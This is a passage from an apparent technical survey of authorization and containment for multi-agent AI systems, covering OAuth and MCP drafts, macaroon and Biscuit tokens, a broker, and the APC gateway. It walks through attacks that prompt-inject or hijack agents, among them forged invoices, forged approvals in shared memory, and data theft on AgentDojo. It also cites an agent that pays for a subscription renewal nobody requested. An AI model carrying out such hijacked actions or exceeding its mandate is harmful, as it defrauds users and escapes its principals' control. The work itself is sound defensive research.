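Eighteen months before the July draft, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, with a signed delegation credential issued by the user. From this credential, a service that an agent contacts could verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that the person gave it the permissions it needs.

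The credential would also describe the agent's abilities and limitations. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment and recommends a diagnosis from the rest of the record, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the credential had stated that the agent could not process video, the portal could have asked for a human review. Such a description would help with honest mistakes, at level 1, but even an accurate description of the payer offers the bank little protection at level 3, because the attacker is using the payer's real abilities.

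The OpenID Foundation's paper, for which South was lead editor, concludes that existing OAuth works well when the user is present and one organization manages both the agents and the tools. South sees gaps when agents work unattended for hours, serve several people with different permissions at once, or pass tasks to agents in other organizations. The paper describes two ways to narrow authority along a chain of agents. Agents can exchange tokens at a central server, which simplifies policy and revocation but adds delay, or they can use tokens that holders can narrow themselves.

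Revocation is harder in a long chain. If the user cancels the orchestrator's access, the payer may still hold a token that works. Systems for broadcasting security events between organizations can notify everyone in the chain of the revocation, provided they have all connected to them. South also suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, since a fast agent can do a lot of damage in the minutes before a token expires. A token good for one payment would stop the payer from making a second even if the revocation notice never arrived, but it would not prevent the first.

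Asking the user to approve every action is unrealistic when an agent takes many of them. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget for more clicks, which the agent turns into hundreds of changes within seconds. People who face that many requests start to approve them by reflex. Both papers therefore propose that software translate the user's instructions from everyday language into formal rules, which ordinary code would then enforce. South expects this to keep an agent within bounds even if it misreads the user's intent, but that depends on the translation being correct. If a model turns "pay my suppliers" into a rule that permits payments to anyone who sends an invoice, the code will allow those payments, and the user will have to read the rules carefully to notice the mistake.

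### Crossing organizations

A real bank has its own authorization server and does not manage the computers on which the payer runs. The draft handles this with another exchange, in which the payer trades its token at its home server for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the bank's server, which issues a token for the bank. This works only if the bank's server already trusts the home server. South points out that SPIFFE depends on control of the infrastructure, because the identity software has to inspect the workload. The bank cannot inspect it, so it has to rely on the operator to identify which agent is calling.

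*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an engineer at Anthropic, adapts the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The bank would set up trust once, using the keys the platform publishes for that customer, and the platform would then sign a grant for each agent. An attacker who stole the signing key could presumably create grants for all of that customer's agents.

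The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Its developer kits recently passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP must work between programs and servers that have never encountered each other. It used to rely on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets any program sign up with an authorization server and receive a client ID. South criticizes this for creating large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person or company.

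The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecates that method in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A program now identifies itself by a web address, where the server finds a document with the program's name, its logo and the addresses to which the server may send codes. Parecki (2025), an author of both this specification and the agent draft, sums up the result as "If you trust example.com, you trust the client." A server can accept any domain or only those on a list. Since an attacker can buy a domain, accepting any domain gives little assurance that the program is honest.

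The method is also weaker for programs on a user's own computer. In an example document from the Model Context Protocol (2026), the program has no key or password to authenticate with, and the server sends the code to an address on the user's machine. Another program on that machine could use the same web address as its name and wait for the code at the local address. Even a genuine name identifies only the application, so the bank still doesn't know which of the application's agents is calling.

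Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules limiting what a dishonest or compromised tool server can do. A program must state which server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass on the ones it receives. If the payer reached the bank through an MCP server, that server would not be allowed to forward the payer's token to other services. Under the July revision, before redeeming an authorization code, the program must also check which authorization server the response came from, if the response includes that information. This check prevents a hostile authorization server from collecting a code that a different one issued.

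These rules would not have stopped the Salesloft Drift theft, in which attackers presented Salesforce tokens to Salesforce. MCP still uses bearer tokens, and it leaves authorization optional. Its procedure for additional permissions also works against attenuation. When a token does not cover an operation, the program requests a new one with the missing scopes plus all those it requested before. This lets the agent keep permissions it still needs, but its authority tends to grow over a long task, making it a more valuable target for attackers.

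### Extending OAuth or designing new formats

The main argument for extending existing standards is that engineers have spent years learning how OAuth deployments fail, and they would have to repeat that work for a new protocol. At the June meeting, Kasselman warned of an "illusion that everything is new" and a tendency to invent protocols for AI. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) finds no fundamentally new concepts in MCP's authorization changes and advises companies to extend their existing identity systems.

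NIST has also leaned toward using existing standards. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk by one of the paper's authors. A later NIST post based on the public comments describes many of the challenges as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". The agency has published a summary of the comments and plans to release more material as it becomes ready, without a fixed comment period.

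Even supporters of the draft within the IETF had doubts about how its parts fit together. Yaron Sheffer, who favoured taking on the work, said in June that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and asked whether a company could use WIMSE without OAuth for its internal tools. According to the minutes of the IETF's July meeting, one participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. For instance, an agent with only a client ID and a password has no identity software to confirm its identity.

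At the same meeting, Karthik Rampalli presented PEDIGREE, one of the proposals for new formats. It adds a record of each delegation on top of workload credentials, and it addresses systems in which sub-agents use the orchestrator's credentials, so that every request appears to come from the orchestrator. Jeff Lombardo and Aaron Parecki, who helped write the agent draft, questioned the premise. Lombardo asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a key, and Parecki suggested that OAuth already had ways to prevent the sharing. Their objection is reasonable, since the payer in the invoice example has its own identifier, key and token.

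A better argument for a new format is that the nested token doesn't let the bank check the delegation chain itself. South wants the service at the end to verify the whole delegation path cryptographically, back to the user. The nested token has only the authorization server's signature, so the bank has to trust that server to have recorded the agents correctly and narrowed the permissions at each step. If the server's policy gives the payer all the permissions the orchestrator had, the bank receives a valid token and can't tell that the orchestrator meant to delegate less.

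## Two prototypes that confine a compromised sub-agent

The bank could check what the orchestrator meant to delegate if the orchestrator could add limits to the token and the payer could not remove them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such a token. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of restrictions, called caveats. Its holder can add caveats without contacting the issuer but cannot remove existing ones.

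Two prototypes from 2026 combine limited tokens with an enforcement point outside the model. Their designers attacked them to find out how much a compromised agent could still do.

### The macaroon chain

Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for payments from the user's account. It has a secret root key, K, and gives the token a random identifier, id. The orchestrator adds two caveats before passing the token to the payer:

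```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 480 dollars")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee = the supplier's account")
```

Each line uses the previous result as its secret key. The bank computes s0 and gives it to the orchestrator with the identifier. The orchestrator computes s1 and s2, then gives the payer the identifier, the text of both caveats, and s2. It keeps s0 and s1 secret.

To make a payment, the payer sends the bank everything it received. The bank knows K, so it can recompute the chain from the identifier and the caveats and compare the result with s2. If they match, the bank checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

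Suppose an attacker takes over the payer and wants to send the money elsewhere. If the attacker deletes the payee caveat, the bank's calculation ends at s1, so the attacker would have to present s1. The payer never received s1, and nobody can feasibly work out an HMAC's key from its output. Removing the 480-dollar limit, or raising it to 4,800, would require s0, which the payer also lacks.

The payer can easily add a caveat, such as an expiry time, because it has s2, which it can use as the key for the next line. It could even add "amount <= 4,800 dollars", but the lower limit would still apply because the bank enforces both limits.

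The chain does not protect against someone who has an earlier version of the token. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can use s0 without any caveats, and so can a hijacked payer if the orchestrator wrote s0 to a log that the payer can read. These caveats limit the size of each payment but not the number of payments. To stop the payer from paying the supplier twice, the bank would have to record which tokens it has accepted.

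A caveat can also require proof from another service, a feature Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. The orchestrator could add a caveat requiring the user's approval app to confirm the payment. The payer would then have to obtain a second macaroon from the app and present both. A cryptographic link between the two prevents a dishonest service from reusing the second one elsewhere.

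### Biscuit

Anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one, as with any HMAC. Birgisson and colleagues therefore accept that only the issuing service can check it. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that this works for a single bank but not for several organizations that have to check the same token.

Biscuit, an open-source token format from the Eclipse Foundation, avoids this with digital signatures. The issuer signs the first block, which contains the rights and a new public key, and puts the matching private key in the token. To add a restriction, a holder writes another block, signs it with that private key, and replaces the key with a new one. The next holder can't remove the added block because the token no longer contains the key that signed it. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain but can't forge a token.

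Because restrictions in Biscuit are short programs in a logic language called Datalog, a holder could add a block that declares a new right. By default, the verifier's rules ignore rights declared in later blocks, so the holder cannot extend a token for reading one file to cover a second.

Macaroons are faster than Biscuit tokens, but the difference hardly matters for agents because a call to a language model usually takes far longer than checking either token. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, which macaroons use, and 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, an older method than the one Biscuit uses. Prakash's agent identity protocol, which is built on Biscuit, could check a token in under a millisecond after five delegations.

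Both formats are bearer tokens by default. A thief who copies the payer's token gets only the narrowed authority, but can use it from any machine.

### The broker and its requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi closed that gap with a broker, a program between the agents and their tools that issues tokens and checks every call. They designed it against four threats:

- An agent becomes a confused deputy.
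- A thief copies a token and uses it from another program.
- Injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task requires.

From these they derived eight requirements:

| Requirement | Threats it addresses |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a grant by a person | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
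| Delegation can only narrow authority | Confused deputy, excess permissions, compromised sub-agent |
| A token works only for its intended holder | Token theft |
| Tokens expire quickly | Token theft, excess permissions |
| Keys and other secrets change automatically | Token theft |
| Revocation reaches the enforcement points promptly | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | All four, by helping investigators |
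| Code outside the model makes every access decision | All four |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement essential, since they assume that an attacker may control the model.

### What common frameworks provide

Before building the broker, Dantuluri and Sundi checked how much of this list existing software covers by default. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow with a script in place of the model, since they were testing how the framework handles a hijacked model's requests. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and relied on the July 2026 specification for MCP.

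LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. If a hijacked agent requested a tool outside its task, the framework would run it unless the developer had added a check. Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of the three is presented as an authorization system.

MCP did better because it builds on OAuth. It fully met the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met five others, but it had no way to narrow authority at each delegation. The finer grades are debatable, since MCP gets different grades for key changes, revocation and logging in a comparison of standards elsewhere in the paper.

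Deployed MCP servers may offer less protection than the specification allows. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication.

An independent audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. It also examined LangChain, another agent framework, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorized. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, because it checked only that the account number had the right format.

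Mellafe Zuvic then put a gate called ScopeGate in front of the tool. It refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list. The final version also blocked 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An earlier version accepted "not a number", a special value that computers use for invalid results, as an amount. It only checked whether the amount exceeded the limit, and that comparison is false for this value. Testing exposed the bug, which was easy to fix.

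### How the broker handles a payment

In the invoice example, the broker would work as follows:

1. The payer proves its identity to the broker with a workload credential like those in the IETF draft.
2. The user logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token that traces back to that login.
3. The orchestrator asks the broker for a token for the payer. The broker creates one that covers only this sub-task, works only with the payer's identity and expires soon.
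4. The payer sends its payment request through the broker. The broker checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, who is presenting it and whether its caveats allow the action. It then records the chain of delegation in a log.
5. If someone revokes the orchestrator's token, the broker also rejects the payer's.

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote their prototype in only about 160 lines of Python. Like macaroons, their tokens use HMAC and caveats, but an agent has to ask the broker to narrow a token, much as in OAuth token exchange. Because the broker both issues and checks the tokens, it doesn't need to share its key with another verifier. But every delegation and tool call depends on the broker, and an attacker who stole its key could create any token.

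### What the broker stopped

For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a system in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to allow. All four threats succeeded against this system, and the broker blocked all four. The comparison system's failure is unsurprising because Dantuluri and Sundi designed it without any of the eight protections.

They also tried 11 direct attacks on the broker, including removing a caveat, presenting another agent's token, delegating a token the agent did not hold and using a token derived from a revoked one. All failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens it was given. Random guesses have practically no chance of matching an HMAC, so that test mainly shows that the code does not accept malformed tokens by accident.

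A simulation measured the blast radius, meaning the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could reach, across 2,000 random delegations. The environment had 8,100 possible actions, each combining a tool with a resource. With the shared bearer token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 every time. With the broker, it could reach exactly the actions the orchestrator had delegated, an average of 1.5.

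The size of that reduction depends on the simulation, since a larger environment or smaller tasks would increase it. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that the sub-agent's reach depends on its task, however large the environment is. The benefit depends on how narrowly the orchestrator delegates. An orchestrator that gave the payer permission for every action would get no protection from the broker.

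The broker took about 2.6 microseconds to decide on each call, so speed is no obstacle. The harder work would be running the identity system and translating real tool calls into the simple tool-resource pairs that the broker accepts. Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they audited, tested it with a live model, or released the code. Their company's commercial product uses different components, so the results don't carry over to it directly.

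### Misuse within the terms of a token

The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies holds only when the token's limits rule out the misuse. Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an agent that is authorized to do what it does but does it for the wrong purpose, and the broker has no information about the purpose. It will refuse a payment to the attacker if the payer's token names the supplier's account, but will let the payment through if the token allows payments to anyone.

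The broker therefore stops a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something outside the token's terms. None of the 11 direct attacks involved an agent misusing an action that its token allowed. Dantuluri and Sundi's standard for agent security does not require a defence against such misuse, only that a hijacked agent not exceed its delegated authority.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats such cases as a separate problem, capability misuse. In its example, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and the assistant looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. The assistant has permission to read the records but doesn't need them to suggest recipes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that limiting an agent's authority without tracking the influence of untrusted text deals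 with only part of the cause.

Checking where the values in a request came from can catch more of this misuse. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets a policy author mark certain values as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. The enforcement code then rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, such as an email. It accepts one that also appears in the user's request or another source the policy author has marked as trusted.

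They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material agents read. Across 949 attacks, the success rate fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used values that the policy did not protect or came through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. When there was no attack, the protection lowered GPT-5.4's task completion rate by 7.2 percentage points. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

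This approach would catch the forged invoice, but it could also block a genuine one. The user asked the orchestrator to pay the supplier but gave no account number, so the number comes only from the email. The payment could go through only if the account also appeared in a trusted source, such as the bank's list of saved payees, which would not include a new supplier.

### A pipeline with a compromised reviewer

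*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad et al., 2026) tests a common arrangement in which one agent reviews another's work before the system acts on it. In its four-part pipeline, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which retrieves documents. A Validator reviews the result, and an Executor carries out the approved action on a database of email records. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, Gemma 4 31B.

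The Executor can check for a single-use, HMAC-signed token that covers the task before it acts. It can also check the action and the resources involved against a policy, without using the Validator's assessment.

Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, of which 36 were safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each one three times. They measured the outcome in two ways:

- The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.
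- The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack got past the Validator's genuine review.

An operator who tracked only the first rate might see no unsafe actions and conclude that the reviewer was working, when another check had stopped them.

The first attack, memory poisoning, replaced the Validator with a routine that wrote forged approvals into the agents' shared memory. In the second, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely stated the task already had approval, and the Validator had to decide whether to accept that claim.

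| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe Action Rate | Judgment Bypass Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With memory poisoning, the bypass rate was necessarily 100% because the real Validator never ran. The useful result is that the Executor carried out every unsafe task without its own checks and none with them. With those checks, a compromised Validator could still approve any task, but its approval alone was not enough to get the task executed.

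### Safe tasks blocked by mistake

The hijacking attack never led to an unsafe action, even with the Executor's checks off. The Validator treated the fake approvals as suspicious and rejected the tasks that came with them, including about half of the safe ones. An attacker could exploit this to stop the system from doing useful work. The Executor's checks do not help, because they can only refuse tasks that the Validator approved, not restore ones it rejected. Safin and colleagues attribute the drop from 59.3% to 49.1% to variation in the Validator's judgment.

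They then added an Observer, a further call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the text. With the Executor's checks on, false blocking fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Judgment Bypass Rate rose from zero to 4.2%, or three of 72 trials, because the Validator now assessed each task on its merits and was sometimes wrong. The Executor refused the unsafe actions in those three trials, the only hijacking trials in which anything unsafe reached its checks.

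The fake approvals were easy for the Observer to detect because they were blatant. In a separate test, it correctly classified all 120 examples with full confidence. A more careful attacker might write a document that influences the Validator without claiming any approval, which would leave the Observer nothing to remove. The attacker still would not control the Executor, because the policy check never reads the retrieved document.

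### Why a valid signature is not permission

Safin and colleagues repeated the memory poisoning attack with each of the Executor's two checks switched on separately, to find out which one provided the protection. The attacker had the signing key. With only the token check, the results were the same as with no protection. The policy check alone worked as well as both together.

The token failed because the attacker could sign a valid approval for an unsafe action. In Safin and colleagues' words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The signature shows that someone with the key approved the request, but not whether the pipeline should ever perform the action. The Executor uses the policy to determine that, independently of the Validator and its key.

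Switching from HMAC to digital signatures would not solve this. The Executor would no longer need the signing key, but the Validator still would, and an attacker who took over the Validator could use it. If the software around the Validator signs whatever its model approves, the attacker could get a signature without stealing the key.

The token would still stop an attacker without the key from forging an approval, applying it to a different task or using it twice. Safin and colleagues expect the token to matter more against such attackers but have not tested that. They ran this comparison with only one random seed, and all their results come from one model and one pipeline.

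Security then depends on the policy being correct. In most of the experiments, the policy was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so those results show that the Executor enforced the policy but not that anyone could have written a good one. Safin and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with a list of permitted actions and resources that they wrote by hand without using the labels. Again, no unsafe action got through. But they wrote both the list and the tasks, so someone else's list might not have fitted as well. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of such a policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an attacker who can influence the list of approved accounts does not need to get around it.

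The handwritten list considered only the action and the resources, yet it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The tasks therefore left out actions that would be acceptable in one situation and harmful in another. For example, paying the supplier is correct the first time but a mistake if the payer has already paid the same invoice.

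## Bounded Agents: checking each action against what came before

Enforcement code can refuse a second payment of the same invoice only if it has a record of the first. It also needs a record of earlier actions to detect some leaks. Suppose an assistant may read the user's confidential files and send email outside the company. Both permissions are reasonable, but an attacker who takes over the assistant can read a contract and then email it to themselves without exceeding the assistant's authority at either step.

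*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication in one agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), based partly on that warning, limits an agent without human supervision to at most two of three similar properties in any session.

Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain (APC) model proposes a more flexible rule. An agent may hold both permissions and use either one, but after any agent in the session has read confidential data, a gateway can block outside email for the rest of that session. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which keeps the session's history where no model can alter it.

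Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, measured how much a reviewer can miss without that wider view. They split protected records into parts that looked harmless alone, then had a system propose sending the reassembled record somewhere it was not allowed to go. Code that reviewed each part separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while code that reviewed the parts together stopped all 480. Permitted uses succeeded equally often under both. Because they made sure every part would pass on its own, the experiment shows how such leaks can happen but does not estimate how often they do.

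### How scopes combine

In APC, an agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions that are forbidden (X). When an orchestrator delegates, the gateway combines the orchestrator's scope with the one defined for the sub-agent's role:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
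```

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and must obey the prohibitions of both. In the invoice example, the calculation might look like this:

| | Orchestrator | Payer's role | Payer in this session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Inbox, bank account | Bank account, ledger | Bank account |
| Action types | Read, send email, pay, edit payee | Read, pay, edit payee | Read, pay, edit payee |
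| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Confidential, restricted | Confidential |
| Forbidden combinations | Read + send email | Edit payee + pay | Both |

The payer cannot use the ledger because the orchestrator had no ledger access to pass on. The ban on editing a payee and paying in the same session stops a hijacked payer from replacing the supplier's saved account number and then sending money to the new account. Like the caveats on a macaroon, these prohibitions accumulate, and no sub-agent can remove them.

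### The delegation budget

A scope does not limit how often an agent acts, so each session also has a delegation budget that caps the depth of the chain, the total blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains, and the computing cost. Each delegation can lower these caps but never raise them. A cap of one irreversible effect would stop the payer from paying the supplier twice.

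The gateway has to count the payment before sending it, or a second request could arrive while the first is still in progress. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes the drawback of this precaution in its own authorization system, where an attempt uses up a permission even if the tool then fails. Under such a rule, a payer that loses its connection could not pay twice, but it also could not retry a payment that never reached the bank.

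### Six checks on every action

The gateway runs six checks, and an action must pass all of them:

1. **Identity:** the caller is a known member of the chain.
2. **Scope:** the action is within the caller's scope, does not complete a forbidden combination, and fits the budget.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and the current policy, so a copy from another session fails.
4. **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval for that exact action and its parameters. The impact score is a weighted sum of irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity.
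5. **Evidence:** the gateway can record the action in a tamper-evident log before it runs.
6. **Intent:** the action fits a description of the task that the user or operator fixed at the start.

On an idle laptop, 99% of these decisions took about a quarter of a millisecond or less.

The approval check depends on a person noticing what is wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, an auditor may receive only summary totals, but an injected instruction has made the agent fill a file called report.csv with the individual invoice records. When the agent later requests permission to share that file with the auditor, the request looks harmless.

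Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional approval prompt, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. With a display that connected those steps to the pending action, they approved 24.2%, but the study was too small to establish that the drop from 32.5% was real. APC ties an approval to exact parameters, so an attacker can't change the request afterwards, but this doesn't help a person who has misunderstood the request.

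### Why the blast radius cannot grow

Muruaga gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for how much harm an action on it could do. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people and systems the action affects, 40% how hard the harm is to reverse, and 20% how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and an outside email 0.78.

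An agent's blast radius is every resource in its scope whose score fits its remaining budget. Suppose an orchestrator with a ceiling of 1.0 has spent 0.14, leaving 0.86, which is enough for any of the four resources. Each delegation cuts the ceiling by 30% by default, so a sub-agent gets a ceiling of 0.7. It also inherits the 0.14 already spent, which leaves 0.56. Even if its scope includes all four resources, it can reach only the calendar entry and the team document.

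The proof that delegation never enlarges the blast radius is short:

1. The sub-agent's resources come from an intersection, so they are all resources the orchestrator also has.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the orchestrator's, and its recorded spending is no lower. Its remaining budget therefore cannot be larger.
3. Any resource that the sub-agent can reach is thus in the orchestrator's scope and within the orchestrator's budget.
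4. The same argument applies at every later delegation.

The second step requires sub-agents to inherit past spending. If they started from zero, an orchestrator that had spent 0.6 of its budget of 1.0 could exceed that budget by delegating to a sub-agent with 0.7 to spend. The proof also requires the gateway to keep the record of spending up to date and to use the same score for each resource throughout the chain.

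The theorem compares each agent only with the one above it. Two sub-agents with 0.56 each could together spend 1.12, more than the orchestrator's remaining 0.86, unless they draw on a shared account. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires the combined budgets of sub-agents working at the same time to fit within what the parent has left. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small blast radius, which can stay the same size all the way down the chain if an operator gives every agent the same broad scope and turns off the default reduction.

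### The composition theorem

Muruaga's other theorem concerns forbidden combinations. It assumes that every outcome the operator wants to prevent requires both action types in at least one pair on the list X, and that the gateway admits actions one at a time. Under those conditions, no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, because an agent would have to complete a listed pair, and the gateway would refuse the second action after recording the first.

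Checking actions one at a time matters when sub-agents work in parallel. If one sub-agent asks to read a contract just as another asks to send an email, simultaneous checks could both run against an empty history and allow both actions.

When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list in one test, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. Some leaks involve none of the listed pairs, such as when an agent reads a file, copies it into another document and then sends an internal message. To block these, the gateway can also forbid longer sequences of actions in a particular order.

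Ordinary work often requires a forbidden pair of actions. A user who asks the assistant to read a report and email it to a colleague needs both actions, so the task description can permit that pair before the session starts. The theorem then covers only the pairs that remain forbidden. If an attacker redirects the email, another check has to stop it.

### Testing with the model already hijacked

Muruaga tested APC on three public benchmarks, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built InjecAgent by combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In 544 of them, the attacker wants to steal data, which takes one step to retrieve the data and another to email it out. In the other 510, the attacker wants to do direct harm with a single call, such as unlocking the user's front door.

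AgentDojo is closer to real use. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments where agents must complete whole tasks. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Ordinary code checks the final state to see whether each succeeded, because the attack might also fool a model used as the judge. The first version had 629 pairs, and the one Muruaga used has 949. The additions include mass data theft tasks from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version of the benchmark.

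In most AgentDojo studies, an attack can fail because the model does not follow the malicious text. Muruaga removed that possibility by having the test software insert the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had issued it. This simulates a level 3 compromise. The assumption is severe but realistic, since attackers hijacked all 13 models at least some of the time in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

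The method works only for attacks whose tool calls the benchmark specifies, so it could be used on 609 of the 949 pairs. For InjecAgent, Muruaga checked whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's call given the actions before it, without running a model.

| Attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
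| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Some attacks failed even without APC because the inserted call came too early, for instance before the agent had seen the data it was meant to steal.

The zero successful data thefts on InjecAgent are limited evidence, because every theft in that benchmark is a retrieval followed by an email, and a list that forbids this pair will catch all 544. AgentDojo is a better test, although *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) found that its standard attacks were weak enough for a simple text filter to stop them all. Inserting the malicious call directly avoids that weakness, since the attack doesn't depend on a model following injected instructions. But the simulated attacker makes a fixed move at a fixed time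 and does not adapt after refusals.

APC also prevented some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, user task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved each action that had failed only the approval check. In banking, completion dropped from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. A company might accept that loss for payments, but for low-risk work it could easily outweigh the benefit.

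### Harm within an allowed action

Of the 609 inserted attacks, 18 succeeded despite APC. In 14 of those, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task. In 12 of these 14, the attacker created a calendar event during a task that already required the agent to write something. The gateway classified both actions as writing, so the intent check could not distinguish them. The other four attacks deleted files, and they succeeded because the list did not forbid reading and deleting in the same session.

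OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of the same problem without an attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a new contract. If the gateway classifies both renewals and invoice payments as "pay", it cannot refuse one and permit the other.

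The forged invoice is a harder case because paying the attacker instead of the supplier is still a single payment of the expected type, with only the account number wrong. Muruaga leaves such parameters to other tools. One is Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), whose rules cover the values in a call and can, for example, allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. Agenra can also require a value to come from a particular source, such as an official address directory. An operator could combine such rules with APC, using the rules to check each payee and APC to refuse forbidden combinations.

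### Who writes the list

In Muruaga's method, a security team sorts every tool into an action type, lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, and finds the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each. The benchmark environments needed between three and nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences. The work is manageable, but every step relies on judgment.

Muruaga also proposes a coverage score, the share of listed outcomes that the restrictions prevent. The workspace list scored 100%, yet the four file deletions succeeded in that environment. The score doesn't account for outcomes missing from the list. Mislabelling tools can also cause errors. In Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two data-export tools had been labelled as writing instead of sending. Muruaga knew the benchmarks when writing the rules and fixed faulty rules before the final runs,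 so a company facing unfamiliar tasks might make more mistakes.

Shi and colleagues have a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program automatically applies revisions that narrow the agent's permissions and asks for approval of those that widen them. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of revisions needed approval. This saves a lot of work, but it goes against Mellafe Zuvic's advice to keep model output out of security policies. A request for wider permissions may also look reasonable to the approver when viewed on its own, which is the problem Hossain and colleagues studied.

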